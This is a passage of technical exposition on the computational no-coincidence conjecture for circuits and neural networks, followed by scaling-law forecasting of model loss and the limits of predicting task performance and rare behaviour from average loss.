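- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept, and
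- for 99% of random circuits, no such advice exists.

If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, which most specialists doubt. For any formula on n variables, we can build a circuit that flips the last n bits of its input exactly when the first n bits, read as an assignment, make the formula false. This circuit has property P if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

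The conjecture requires less than a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n has property P with a probability of about 37%. V must accept every circuit that has the property, so pointing out the unchanged bits should be enough for V to accept, even though most circuits of this type lack the property. Advice is therefore evidence that makes the property less surprising.

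*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This version requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it doesn't meet the condition, but ReLU minus its average does.

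If the conjecture is true, a short explanation exists for every such coincidence, but it may be infeasible to find. The Center also admits that V might accept advice that nobody would regard as an explanation. Even if the conjecture is true, it may never be proved. The Center suspects it is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

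If it is false, every checking program either misses some circuits with the property or accepts too many random ones. The Center writes that this might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. A particular trained network could still have a short explanation, because the circuits that a program gets wrong can differ from program to program and need not include that network. The limits we get from random tests would also be unaffected, since they don't depend on knowing why a network works.

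### From small models to large ones

Developers also make forecasts about networks that they have not yet trained. They train a series of small models, measure each one's loss (its average surprise at the next token in new text) and fit a curve such as

loss = c + a / (computation)^b,

where c is the part that no amount of training removes. For example, let c be 1.7, and suppose that the loss falls from 2.7 to 2.5 when the computation increases tenfold. The removable part has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8, so after another tenfold increase we expect it to be 0.64 and the loss to be 2.34.

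OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted an average success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

Performance on particular tasks is usually harder to forecast than loss. A meta-analysis that Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho published in 2025 found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and each is correct independently with the same probability:

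| Accuracy per token | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Steady improvement in per-token performance looks like a sudden new ability on the task, and a small error in forecasting per-token performance becomes a large error in forecasting task performance.

An accurate forecast of a model's average loss reveals little about its rare behaviour. If the loss is ten units higher than expected on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001. No fitted curve is precise enough to show that increase, though the error could be serious if the token is, for example, the dose on a prescription.

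An average also doesn't determine individual outputs. Two models can have the same loss and give different answers to most questions, just as two of the 10-bit adders can make five errors each with none in common. A forward pass is still the best way to predict the output for a particular prompt, but a developer has to sample to learn how often the model makes mistakes across all its users.
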